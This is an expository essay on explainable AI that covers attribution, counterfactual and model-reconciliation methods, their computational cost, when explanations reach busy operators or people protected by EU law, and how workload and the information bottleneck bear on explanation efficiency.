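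The difference matters if the planner suspects that the temperature sensor is reading too high. At a normal temperature the score would be 0.4, and the aid would not recommend an inspection. She needs the counterfactual to see this, because the attribution might lead her to conclude that temperature is a minor factor and that the recommendation would stand without it. An engineer who wants to know which input raises scores most would learn more from the attribution.

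The Shapley values explain the score, so they would stay the same if the aid recommended inspections at 0.4 instead of 0.5, even though a normal temperature would then no longer reverse the advice. One can also calculate Shapley values for the decision itself, with 1 for "inspect" and 0 for "don't inspect". At the original threshold, vibration and temperature then get 0.5 each, because the aid recommends an inspection only if both are high. An attribution should therefore state whether it explains the score or the decision, and which baseline it uses.

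### Model reconciliation

None of these methods takes account of what the receiver already believes. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) starts from those beliefs. It studies planning programs, which use a description of the situation, the goal and the available actions to find an optimal plan. If the plan is also optimal according to the receiver's beliefs, it needs no explanation. Otherwise, the explanation is the smallest set of corrections to those beliefs that would make the plan optimal according to them.

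Suppose a driver has to get to the hangar. She expects the main road to take 20 minutes, the river road 30 and the ring road 35. Her navigation program sends her along the river road because its data include a landslide on the main road. "The main road is blocked" is a sufficient explanation, because she will then expect the river road to be the fastest open route. The program doesn't need to mention anything else she is wrong about on the roads.

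Formally, the method looks for the fewest corrections such that

cost of the plan = lowest cost of any plan

when both costs use the person's corrected beliefs. Every correction has to agree with the program's own description. The search starts from the person's beliefs and tries one correction, then two, and so on, checking each time whether the plan has become the cheapest.

The smallest explanation can become invalid when the person learns something else. Suppose a new junction has cut seven minutes from the ring road, but roadworks there add ten, so the drive takes 38 minutes. If the driver later hears only about the junction, she will think the ring road takes 28 minutes and that the program chose badly. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore defined a second kind of explanation, which stays valid whatever else the person learns from the program's description. For the driver, it would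 be "the main road is blocked, and roadworks add ten minutes to the ring road".

Chakraborti and colleagues tested the method on standard planning problems by deleting parts of the program's description to simulate a person's beliefs. In problems about stacking blocks, the smallest explanation needed only two or three of the ten differences between the two descriptions. In problems about deliveries, it needed four or five of the five differences, so it was hardly shorter than listing everything. There may also be more than one smallest explanation. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, reports that users value some corrections more than others even when they are equivalent in theory.

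The method's biggest weakness is that the program needs the person's beliefs in the same formal language as its own. Chakraborti and colleagues assumed that it had them. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a later version that looks for one explanation to fit several possible sets of beliefs. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) relies more on the user's question. If the driver asks "why not the ring road?", the program adds the ring road as a requirement and plans again. She can then compare 38 minutes with 30, and the program needs no model of her beliefs.

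Another approach is to use a language model, which needs no formal description of the user's beliefs but can't guarantee the smallest explanation. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a wheelchair with a robotic arm. If the user asks why the arm can't grasp a greenish cup, the language model checks the robot's records to see whether the robot can recognise such a cup, whether its cameras have located one and whether something else has to happen first. It then reports the mismatch between the question and the records.

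Besch and colleagues also let the user correct the robot. If the robot explains that it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the program will change its record. The 2017 method allowed corrections only to the person's beliefs, which makes sense if the program is right, but the program's record may be out of date if, for example, the driver has just seen a crew clear the landslide.

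### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs | Work involved |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | the model's outputs, parts to remove and a measure of closeness | one run of the model per variant |
| Shapley attribution | the model's outputs and a baseline | up to 2ⁿ runs for n inputs |
| Counterfactual search | the model's outputs and a measure of distance; access to the model's internals makes it faster | depends on the search |
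| Model reconciliation | the program's description and the person's beliefs | one planning problem per set of corrections tried |

Whether a method can work in real time depends largely on these needs. On a laptop, Ribeiro and colleagues' LIME took under three seconds to run 5,000 variants through a model made of 1,000 decision trees. Explaining one prediction of an image-recognition network took about ten minutes, which would be acceptable for the planner but too slow for the pilot.

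Exact Shapley values become impractical as inputs are added, because each new input doubles the number of combinations to run. If each run takes a thousandth of a second, three inputs (eight combinations) take less than a hundredth of a second, 20 inputs (about a million) take 17 minutes, and 30 inputs (about a billion) take 12 days. Sampling some of the combinations is faster but gives only an estimate. Access to the model's internals also helps. Lundberg and Lee showed that if a model is linear and its inputs are independent, the Shapley values follow directly from its weights. For neural networks, they proposed an approximation that works backwards through the layers.

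Internal access similarly helps counterfactual search. A program that can calculate how the output responds to a small change in each input can use the results to choose a search direction. Without this information, it has to try changes and run the model on each. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* describes a search method that uses the model's internals. The title means that the reader doesn't have to understand those internals.

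Model reconciliation gets much slower as the number of differences between the program's description and the person's beliefs grows. In the 2017 block-stacking tests, the search took between 2 and 19 seconds with three differences, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours with ten. A navigation program could explain one blocked road before the next junction, but probably not a long list of misunderstandings.

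### Language models and agents

LIME can in principle be applied to a language model, but the input can be thousands of words long, and each run of the model takes time and costs money. *TracLLM* (2025) describes a version of LIME that removes passages from the input and records how likely the model is to produce the same answer without them. The paper found that this version performed less well than it could on long texts.

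Using bigger pieces of the prompt as inputs can reduce the number of runs. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) treats each sentence as one input, which leaves about 15 to 24 inputs. These can still be combined in between 33,000 and 17 million ways, so the method has to sample the combinations. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which applies Shapley values to language models that read financial text, identifies computation as a notable limitation and suggests grouping the inputs.

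Another way is to use a smaller model as a stand-in. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) takes an answer from a large model and has a small, open one calculate how likely that answer is under altered prompts. This avoids repeated calls to the large model. However, the likelihoods come from the small model, so they explain the large one only if the two respond to the changes in similar ways. *Focus-LIME* (2026) also uses a stand-in model, but only to narrow down which parts of a long text to test.

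Removing words can also leave text that nobody would write. Deleting "not" from "not bad" reverses the meaning, and other deletions produce nonsense. *LIME-LLM* (2026) has a language model write fluent variants instead. Counterfactual searches usually swap words, as *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) explains. For example, a program might change "terrible" to "great" in a film review and run the model again to see whether its verdict changes. *LAMP* (2025) builds its surrogate from the reasons a language model gives for its own answer, so it depends on those reasons being reliable.

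Explaining an *agent*, a system that takes a series of actions to reach a goal, is harder still. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) calculates Shapley values for the tools a language-model agent can use, such as a calculator or a stock-price service. The method runs the agent with different sets of tools and measures how similar each reply is to the original. For eight tools, this took about 130 runs, even after leaving out about half of the possible sets. Horovicz concedes that real-time explanations remain challenging. The scores measure only how much each tool influenced the reply, so a tool that supplied a wrong figure could score highly.

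Running an agent again can have consequences if its tools do things in the world. One of Horovicz's eight tools booked hotels, so 130 runs with a live booking service could book many rooms. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) avoids repeated runs by using the record of a single run to divide credit among several agents. The method uses a language model to judge which contributions mattered, so its accuracy depends on those judgements.

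For counterfactuals, the program also has to work out how the world would have responded. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) considers an operator who gives a network-management agent a goal and later wonders what would have happened with different wording. The agent might have issued different commands, and the network would have responded to those, so answering the question requires simulating the network as well as rerunning the agent.

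The same output can also mean different things in different situations. In an example from *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025), an agent meets a bear in the woods and picks option 2, which is to hide. Suppose we ask what it would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle. A method that uses only the text of the output will make "2" more likely, but in the jungle option 2 is to face the lion. The paper proposes comparing the meaning of the actions instead, in this case how cautious they are.

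Counterfactuals are also at an early stage for agents that learn by trial and error. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied them only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) write in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that it takes a lot of computation to verify that a change is the smallest one that would alter an agent's action.

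An agent can also produce what looks like the output of these methods without calculating it correctly. *XABPs* (Fettke, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) sketches a purchasing agent whose instructions list LIME and SHAP among its tools. In the sample output, a supplier scores 4.05 out of 10, below the pass mark of 5, and according to the explanation, meeting the compliance requirements would raise the score to 6.3. But compliance counts for only a quarter of the total, and the supplier already has 3 out of 10 for it, so a perfect 10 would add 1.75 points, for a total of 5.8. The predicted score is therefore wrong, though the advice is sound because the supplier would still pass. The paper presents the output as an illustration, not a test of the agent.

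## When can an explanation be delivered?

An explanation is useful only once somebody has time to take it in, even if a program can produce it instantly. The National Academies committee thought that people generally can't absorb long explanations at busy moments, and need them either while they are still considering a recommendation or after the action is over. Timing also limits what an explanation can achieve. The planner can still change tomorrow's schedule if she learns the aid's reasons this afternoon, but if she learns them next week, she can only apply them to other engines.

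### The decision, the action and the explanation

An AI system makes a decision, then presents it or carries it out, and someone may get an explanation at some point. Suppose the maintenance aid decides at 2:00 that the left engine needs an inspection, and the recommendation appears on the planner's screen at 2:10. If she gets an explanation at 2:05, between the decision and the recommendation, it is anticipatory: "Left engine vibration has risen for twenty flights. A recommendation to inspect will follow."

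The planner also has a decision to make. If she has until 4:00 to take the aircraft out of the schedule, an explanation at 3:00 can still influence her, even though the aid has already made its decision, but an explanation at 5:00 is too late. The committee meant the person's decision when it wrote that a system could explain a recommended course of action "before a decision is to be made".

Leue and colleagues classify an explanation's timing by comparing t_E, the time of the explanation, with t_X, the time of whatever it explains, which they call X. The explanation comes before X if t_E < t_X, during X if t_E = t_X, and after X if t_E > t_X. In one of their examples, a man tries several times to get coffee from a smart machine and gives up. He later learns from his phone that the machine was still cleaning itself, so t_E > t_X.

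Whether an explanation is "ante-hoc" or "post-hoc" depends on the event it is timed against. Suppose a self-driving car decides to slow down, immediately announces "truck ahead", and brakes seven seconds later. The announcement comes before the braking but after the decision, so it is both ante-hoc and post-hoc under the formal definition. A writer who uses either word therefore has to specify the event. The definition also leaves out the time by which the receiver has to act, which matters most to the planner.

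A program can explain a decision it hasn't made yet, if it can predict it. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, did this with a program that steers a ship clear of other vessels. They simulated the traffic five seconds ahead, ran the program on the result, and repeated these steps until the program first departed from the planned route. They could then explain the manoeuvre before the ship reached the place where it would begin. If another vessel turns unexpectedly in the meantime, the program might choose a different manoeuvre, and the supervisor would have an explanation for one that didn't take place.

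### Training and briefing

Before a flight, an instructor can tell the pilot how the aid generally behaves, for example that it reacts to slow drifts and often misses cracked blades. Researchers call this a *global* explanation. It can change what the pilot expects from the aid, when she overrides it, and whether the airline uses it at all. A *local* explanation covers one decision, such as a particular warning. Nobody can give one before the flight, because the readings that will trigger the warning don't exist yet.

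Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *Trust me on this*, tested a briefing for people who supervise a self-driving car and can take over from it. They showed people a few recordings of the car's driving in advance, because they thought it might not be feasible to explain each situation as it arose and expect the supervisor to decide immediately.

The difficulty was choosing the recordings. Empty roads are common, but a supervisor learns little of use from seeing the car change lanes on one for no reason, because it does little harm there. Menkes and colleagues tried several ways of scoring a set of recordings. To compute the score they tested on supervisors, they trained a second program on the set and measured how well it predicted the car's actions in situations it hadn't seen. They assumed that if a program could learn the car's habits from a set, a person could too.

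The car in the experiment drove well in three lanes of a simulated highway, but in the leftmost lane it only accelerated or only braked. Participants watched five recordings from either a high-scoring set or a low-scoring one. They then saw pairs of paused scenes and chose the one in each pair where they would take over from the car. Five of the ten pairs had a correct answer. Among 160 participants, those who had seen the high-scoring set did better (p = 0.02, meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the sets were equally good).

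This is evidence that the content of a briefing matters, but not that a briefing is better than none, because every participant got one. The participants also judged paused scenes, which is much easier than deciding whether to grab the wheel of a moving car. In a pilot study by the same team, when a set included a collision, people tended to associate it with other collision scenes, regardless of the car's speed or lane changes. A dramatic example in a briefing may therefore distract people from the habits it was supposed to illustrate.

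Briefings can also affect how people react when something goes wrong. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) found that drivers temporarily lost trust in an automated car after it malfunctioned or handed back control. Giving them information about the system before their first drive prevented this drop. Keeping that trust is reasonable if, for example, the driver already knew that the system fails in heavy rain and it then does. A driver who had heard only praise for the system probably should trust it less after a failure.

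### Before the person decides

An explanation given with a recommendation can change whether the person follows the recommendation. The planner has time to check the aid's reasons against what she knows about the sensor and to call the mechanics. If the aid has failed to account for something, she can still reject its advice.

Jose and colleagues tested explanations at this stage with four experienced ship's officers. Their collision-avoidance program gives every possible course and speed a penalty score with seven parts, including the risk of collision, breaches of the collision regulations and deviation from the planned speed. The program proposes the manoeuvre with the lowest total and compares it with the original route and with one alternative, such as slowing down or turning the other way. In each comparison, the explanation mentions only the part of the score on which the proposal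 improves most. For example, the officer might read that the proposed turn keeps the ship farther from an oncoming vessel.

Each officer watched videos of four traffic situations, each video starting some time before the manoeuvre, and then accepted or declined the program's proposal. The officers accepted in 12 of 16 cases. Three of the four refusals came in a situation with two oncoming vessels, where the officers wanted to contact the other ships and agree on a manoeuvre that broke one of the regulations. The program could not negotiate, so no explanation of its costs would have addressed what they wanted to do.

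The officers generally found that the explanations helped them understand the program, but were less sure that they contained enough information for a decision. Their answers also suggested that the explanations added to their workload. One officer paid little attention to them in a simple encounter because the ship's path on the map was enough. Another thought the explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. The officers disagreed about when explanations should appear.

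With only four participants, the study is mainly useful for deciding what to test next. All four saw explanations in every trial, so the study can't show whether the explanations changed their decisions. They could also pause and rewind the videos, so their situation was closer to that of the planner with her free afternoon than to that of an officer on the bridge with another ship approaching.

### While the system acts

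A pilot on approach has a few seconds at most to take in an explanation, which can affect whether she intervenes and what she expects to happen next. Even if she can't intervene, the explanation can prepare her. Similarly, a passenger who hears "bumpy air ahead" can't do anything about the turbulence but won't be startled by it.

The most direct experiment on timing involves cars. Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look who's talking now*, put 32 drivers in a simulator and had each of them ride in an automated car four times. Each ride lasted six to eight minutes and included three unexpected events. The rides differed in what the car told the driver:

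- In one ride, the car gave no explanation.
- In another, it gave an explanation seven seconds before it acted, such as "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down."
- In another, it gave an explanation within a second after it acted, such as "Roadway obstruction, changed lanes."
- In the remaining ride, it explained what it wanted to do and asked for permission seven seconds later.

After each ride, the drivers rated their trust in the car on a seven-point scale. Trust was highest when the explanation came before the action, and significantly higher than with no explanation (p = 0.013), a late explanation (p = 0.018) or a request for permission (p = 0.04). When Du and colleagues averaged the trust ratings for early and late explanations, the result was not significantly higher than with no explanation.

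Drivers also preferred the car that explained early to the ones that gave no explanation or asked permission. Du and colleagues say their results supported their prediction that people would prefer early explanations to late ones, but they report no significant result for that comparison. They found no significant differences in anxiety or workload. Asking permission may have backfired, because drivers rated that car as less intelligent than the one that only explained what it was about to do.

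These results are hard to interpret, partly because an early explanation also warns the driver that the car is about to brake, and a warning may be all the driver wants. To separate the effects of the warning and the reason, the experiment would have needed a ride in which the car announced "slowing down" without saying why. The events also differed between rides. Only the ride with late explanations included a truck that stopped abruptly, which could have lowered trust by itself. Finally, Du and colleagues told the drivers not to take control, so the experiment measured how they felt about the car, not whether they supervised it better.

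Earlier studies fit the same pattern. Du and colleagues cite three in which explanations given before the action made people view the car more favourably, at least when they included the reason. They also cite one by Körber and colleagues in which an explanation given after the car had asked the driver to take over didn't increase trust. However, the drivers in that study felt they understood the system and its requests better. Trust may therefore be the wrong measure for a late explanation if its main purpose is to improve the driver's mental model for the next trip.

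### On request

Jose and colleagues suggest that supervisors might do best with explanations on request. The officer in the simple encounter could then do without one, while the officer watching several ships could ask for one. MYCIN's WHY command worked this way. The timing of the request affects what the explanation can still change. The planner, for example, could ask before her decision or a month after it.

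This arrangement relies on people knowing when they need an explanation. People usually ask when something surprises them. The planner who doesn't know that a free hangar brought the inspection forward has no reason to ask. An anticipatory explanation can still reach her if the designers foresaw the misunderstanding. Asking also takes effort, and operators often have the least time to ask when they most need an explanation.

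Some evidence suggests that such a choice adds little. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that people used automation more accurately when it gave them more information about itself. People who could choose how much information to see were no more accurate than people with a fixed setting. The experiment concerned the level of detail on a display, so it bears only indirectly on requests for explanations. Still, it is a reason to doubt that operators will reliably pick what they need.

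### After the event

An explanation given after the aircraft has landed comes too late to affect the approach, but it can change how the pilot reads the next warning. It can also lead engineers to correct the aid or the airline to change its procedures, and an investigator can use it to determine whether a mistake was the pilot's or the aid's. At this stage there is time for detail and follow-up questions.

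Reviews of this kind work well among people. In a 2013 meta-analysis of 46 samples and 2,136 participants, Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli found that debriefs improved performance by about 25% on average compared with control groups. An AI system's explanations may not have the same effect, because a debrief also lets colleagues correct each other and agree on what to do next time, and most AI systems take no part in that.

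An explanation given after a decision helps people predict later decisions only if the system still behaves as it did. If engineers retrained an aid that warns pilots on Monday, an explanation of the previous Friday's warning describes a version no longer in use. A pilot who studies it may become more confident in predictions that are now wrong. Investigators need the old version and its inputs to reconstruct the decision, so an airline that wants to be able to explain past warnings has to decide in advance what to save.

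### The dispute between Endsley and Miller

Endsley and another human-factors researcher, Christopher Miller (not the Tim Miller who reviewed the psychology of explanation), disagree about how much an operator should learn about a system while it is working. How often the system changes is central to their disagreement.

Endsley argues that operators predict what a system will do from the mental model they formed in training. A system that learns can change after that, and their predictions may then go wrong without their noticing. In a 2019 talk published by the National Academies, a speaker told human-factors specialists that engineers may update such systems every day, week or month, so operators "can't just train once and be done". The remedy is a display that tells operators, as they work, what the system is doing and what it will do next, which Endsley describes in *Supporting Human-AI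 Teaming* as current and prospective information.

Miller argues that people hand work to a machine because they have too much to do, so reading about the machine's work uses up some of the attention that automation was supposed to free. At the busiest moments, the pilot will either miss the information or stop watching something else, either of which could be dangerous. In some work, such as military operations with jammed radio links, the information may not reach the operator at all. Miller therefore wants to move most of it into planning and briefing before the mission and debriefing after it.

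A briefing beforehand can allow later messages to be shorter. Suppose the pilot learned before take-off that the aid lights an amber lamp when vibration is rising but the engine should last until landing, and a red one when the engine may not last that long. On approach, she needs only the colour of the lamp. Without the briefing, the display would have to explain all this while she was trying to land.

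The example also supports Endsley. If an update last night changed what the amber lamp means, the briefing has made the pilot confidently wrong. She would have been safer with a slightly longer message that gave the current vibration and the level at which the aid predicts trouble.

They disagree only about the shorter information on a live display, including a brief reason for what the system is doing. Neither wants the pilot to read a page about bearings on final approach, since Endsley also assigns most explanation to quieter times. The disagreement depends on two questions of fact. The first is whether systems change faster than people can be briefed. There is plenty of time to tell pilots about a change to an aid that is updated once a month, but no briefing could keep up with one that learns during the flight. The second is how much attention the live information takes, which depends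 on the display and the operator's other tasks.

Some evidence supports live displays. The National Academies committee cites an experiment by Mercado and colleagues in which people had to decide when to use a software agent's recommendations. Adding the agent's reasoning to basic information about its plans raised correct use of its advice by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding its uncertainty raised correct use by a further 2% and correct rejection by 14%. The participants didn't report a higher workload. The committee found a similar pattern in most of the studies it reviewed that measured perceived workload, although one reported an increase.

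This counts against the claim that live information is always too much to absorb. But Mercado's experiment didn't compare the display with a briefing that contained the same information, so it can't show that the information had to be live. Du's experiment doesn't settle this either, because it moved explanations by a few seconds and the drivers had nothing else to do. In Menkes's experiment, nobody received live explanations.

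A better test would give the same information to different groups of pilots at different times. One group would get it in a briefing, another on a live display, and a third in both places, and all would fly simulated approaches of varying difficulty. Halfway through, the experimenters would change how the aid works for half of each group and update the briefing only after a delay. They would measure how often the pilots correctly overrode the aid and how well they flew. If Endsley is right, the pilots with only a briefing should make more mistakes after the change. If Miller is right, the pilots with the live display should fly worse on the hardest approaches, even if they understand the aid better.

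Both effects could easily appear, and the question would then be which information to give at which time. Barber, a researcher at the company SoarTech, has proposed guidelines for spreading information across the time before, during and after a task. A sensible division would cover the aid's stable behaviour in the briefing and use the live display for current readings and any changes since the pilot last trained, which a briefing can't contain. This makes Endsley's argument the stronger one wherever systems change without notice. Airlines could strengthen Miller's argument by telling pilots about updates before installing them.

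### Explanations required by law

The planner and the pilot need explanations to do their jobs. The law more often concerns the person the decision is about, who may have no part in running the system. That person usually isn't in the middle of an urgent task when the explanation arrives, and the time limit is instead a deadline for the organisation that has to provide it.

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as insufficient. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025). She asked how the agency had arrived at its assessment, and the dispute went to the Court of Justice of the European Union as case C-203/22. The court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025),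 states that the person is entitled to an explanation of how the decision was made, and that the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision.

The right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the court as interpreting this to mean an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The word "actually" seems to rule out plausible reasons that played no part in the assessment. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so the company can't comply by sending its source code. The Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* summarises the requirement as explaining the procedure and principles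 instead of disclosing the algorithm.

The company can't withhold information just because it believes the information includes a trade secret. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that the company has to inform an authority or a court, which then weighs the interests of both sides.

Under Article 12 of the GDPR, an organisation normally has one month to answer a request, and can take two more if the request is complex. A month is long enough for any of the methods in the previous section, including an overnight counterfactual search. By then the customer may have found another phone contract, but the explanation can still help her correct a mistake in her data or contest the result. It may also help her avoid another refusal, since other companies could be using the same credit rating.

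Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act provides a related right. If an organisation bases a decision about a person on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, she can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies even if a human made the final decision, but only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right. It sets no deadline for the reply. The article was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, though the EU has since revised the timetable for high-risk systems.

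A month's delay is harmless only if the organisation keeps good records. Suppose a lender retrains its model every week and saves neither the old versions nor the data it used for each applicant. When a rejected applicant asks for an explanation, the lender can run her details through the current model and explain that result. The explanation may arrive before the deadline, but it will describe a different model from the one the lender used to reject her.

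## What makes an explanation efficient for a busy person?

One way to define an explanation's efficiency is how much understanding a person gains for the time and attention she spends on it. Shortness alone isn't enough, since the planner can read the word "inspect" in an instant and learn none of the reasons for it. The aid's complete log would give her every reason but take all afternoon to read.

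Moving long explanations to quieter periods makes them less of a burden, but some explanations have to reach people while they are busy. Designers then have to reduce the time and attention the explanation itself takes, which means measuring both. They can time an explanation, but attention is harder to measure, and researchers usually estimate it through workload.

### How researchers measure workload

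The most common method of measuring workload is a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After finishing a task, people rate how mentally and physically demanding it was, how rushed they felt, how well they did, how hard they worked and how frustrated they were. The questionnaire is cheap and researchers have validated it, but it relies on memory and gives one result for the whole task, so it can't show which moments were too demanding.

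Researchers can also measure performance. A pilot in a simulator might fly an approach while doing a *secondary task*, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on. If she presses it later when an explanation is on the display, the explanation is probably using some of her spare attention. Researchers can also make the approach harder and see when her flying gets worse. Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)*, recommend using NASA-TLX together with measures of performance.

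Physiological measures of workload use signs such as heart rate, skin properties and eye movements. They can track workload from moment to moment, but Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) note in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* that these measures tend to be more invasive and are hard to use outside experiments.

A study of whether an explanation is efficient needs to measure at least workload, time and understanding. A low workload score isn't enough, because a pilot who ignores the explanation will report no extra strain but will learn nothing from it. An explanation can also slow people down without making them feel busier. The National Academies committee cites a 1994 experiment by Endsley and Kiris in which the way a system displayed its confidence significantly affected how long people took to decide.

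The kind of attention an explanation uses also matters. Sanneman and Shah describe a model by the psychologist Christopher Wickens in which people have separate pools of mental resources, such as one for seeing and one for hearing. A pilot watching the runway may find it easier to hear "vibration steady" than to read it, though not while a controller is talking to her. Sanneman and Shah also distinguish the load of a single explanation from the load of all the explanations a person gets over a period. A five-word reason is easy to take in, but an aid that gave one every ten seconds could overload the pilot.

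### Why the findings on workload conflict

Most of the workload studies that the National Academies committee reviewed, including Mercado's, found no rise in perceived workload when a system disclosed more about itself. However, one by Kunze and colleagues found a rise when a system displayed its uncertainty. Sanneman and colleagues found similarly mixed results in research on explainable AI, with workload rising in some studies, falling in others and hardly changing in others.

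An explanation can both add work and save it. A planner has to read the sentence "vibration has risen on the left engine but not on the right", but without it she might have spent ten minutes comparing the two engines' records. The same sentence would only add to a pilot's work during an approach, because she would never have looked up the records then. Whether an explanation raises workload therefore depends partly on what the person would have done without it.

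The studies also differed in the information they gave people, the tasks they used, and how they measured workload. Some people may find the same display harder than others do. The committee cites research in which the effect of extra information depended on the operator's personality, and too much information sometimes did harm. A small experiment can also miss a small increase in workload, so a finding of "no added workload" doesn't rule one out.

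Mercado's result is good evidence that useful reasons don't have to overload people, but it doesn't show that a designer can keep adding reasons without any downside. Even in that experiment, adding the agent's uncertainty barely improved people's use of correct advice, though it helped them reject bad advice. Designers need a way to tell which information is worth the attention it takes.

### The information bottleneck

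Sanneman and colleagues took such a method from information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another. They used it to explain *reward functions*, which tell an AI agent how good each situation is. A complete explanation would list the reward for every situation. A shorter one puts situations into groups and describes the groups. The *information bottleneck* method looks for the grouping that maximises

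I(Y;Z) − β · I(X;Z)

X is the exact situation, Y is its reward and Z is the group that the explanation puts the situation in. I stands for mutual information, the number of bits you learn about one quantity from knowing another. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

- I(Y;Z), the *informativeness*, is how much the group reveals about the reward.
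- I(X;Z), the *complexity*, is how much the group reveals about the exact situation.
- β is the price of complexity. A higher β produces fewer and broader groups.

Suppose an agent can be in any of four equally likely cells, A, B, C and D, with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. Identifying the cell takes two bits, and identifying the reward takes one. The last column below gives the average squared error when someone guesses the reward knowing only the cell's group.

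| Explanation | Complexity | Informativeness | Objective | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one group (ABCD) | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 | 0.25 |
| groups AB and CD | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 − β | 0 |
| groups AC and BD | 1 bit | 0 bits | −β | 0.25 |
| every cell separately | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 − 2β | 0 |

Grouping AB and CD keeps all the information about the reward and is half as complex as listing the cells. It is the best explanation for any β between 0 and 1. If β is above 1, the penalty for even one bit of complexity outweighs the value of the information it adds, so the method puts all the cells in a single group, which explains nothing. Grouping AC and BD is as complex as grouping AB and CD but useless, because each group contains one good cell and one bad one.

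The pilot's amber and red warning lamps similarly sort hundreds of possible vibration readings into two groups. But the best groups depend on what the receiver wants to predict. A mechanic deciding which part to replace would learn very little from the two colours and would need different groups.

### Testing the bottleneck on people

The method counts bits, but people don't necessarily find one bit as easy as another. Sanneman and colleagues therefore tested whether complexity predicts workload and whether lost information predicts worse understanding. For lost information they used *reward distortion*, the error in the last column of the table:

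D = average of (Ŷ − Y)²

Here Ŷ is the best guess of the reward given the group. They preferred this to I(Y;Z) because mutual information doesn't take into account how wrong a guess is. If the true reward is 1, a guess of 0.9 is nearly right and a guess of −1 is badly wrong. Their experiments are therefore evidence about a closely related objective, not about the first term of the original one.

In the grid task, each square of a five-by-five grid had a reward between −1 and 1. In one grid the rewards were random, and in the other they fell steadily with distance from the best square. Participants saw a heat map that divided the grid into one to eight regions. They then ranked a set of features by importance, drew the route they thought would earn the most, and filled in the NASA-TLX questionnaire.

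Good groupings normally lose less information as they become more complex, which would have made it hard to separate the effects of complexity and information loss. Sanneman and colleagues therefore also made maps with the wrong grouping, such as vertical strips that showed a square's column but not its reward. Like the groups AC and BD, these maps were as complex as the good ones but gave people much less information.

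The colour task worked the same way, except that the reward depended on how much blue a colour contained. The reward either rose smoothly with the amount of blue or changed in steps. Participants had to plan a route that collected the most valuable coloured samples. After exclusions, each task had 45 participants.

Sanneman and colleagues measured the relationships with Spearman correlations, which are 1 if two quantities always rise together, −1 if one always falls as the other rises, and around 0 if there is no consistent trend.

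| Task | Complexity and workload | Distortion and feature ranking | Distortion and route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, random rewards | 0.53 | −0.83 | −0.68 |
| Grid, smooth rewards | 0.23 (not significant) | −0.97 | −0.63 |
| Colours, smooth rewards | 0.24 (not significant) | −0.47 | not significant |
| Colours, stepped rewards | 0.18 (not significant) | −0.40 | not significant |

Workload tended to rise with map complexity in all four cases, but the correlation was significant in only one. When Sanneman and colleagues combined the two versions of each task and allowed for differences between people, the relationship was significant in both tasks. It seems real but fairly weak.

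The correlations with feature ranking are much stronger, especially in the grid. Some of that strength probably comes from the design, because a map with only one region contains nothing to rank and its readers were bound to do badly. People did at least use the information in the better maps, which they might not have done if the maps had been confusing.

The route results suggest that the position of an explanation matters too. In the grid task, the heat map covered the grid where people planned their route. In the colour task it was separate, so they had to look up what each colour was worth and then apply that to the route. Sanneman and colleagues think better maps didn't lead to significantly better routes, possibly because of this extra step and because some people found the best route by guessing.

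The biggest limitation for a busy receiver is that participants had no time limit. The grid survey took 19.5 minutes on average and the colour survey took 28. A participant who found an eight-region map difficult could study it for longer, which the pilot can't do. The questionnaire covered the ranking and the route as well as the map. The experiments therefore connect complexity with reported effort, but they don't measure how much people understood per second of reading.

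### When is an explanation worth reading?

Even a well-grouped explanation is useless if the receiver doesn't read it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people choose whether to do so, though not necessarily consciously. People can do a task themselves, check the AI system's answer or accept it unchecked. Accepting takes almost no effort, but the answer may be wrong. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, people weigh the effort of each option against what they expect to gain from it. They will check an explanation if that is much easier than doing the task themselves and if a correct answer is worth enough to them.

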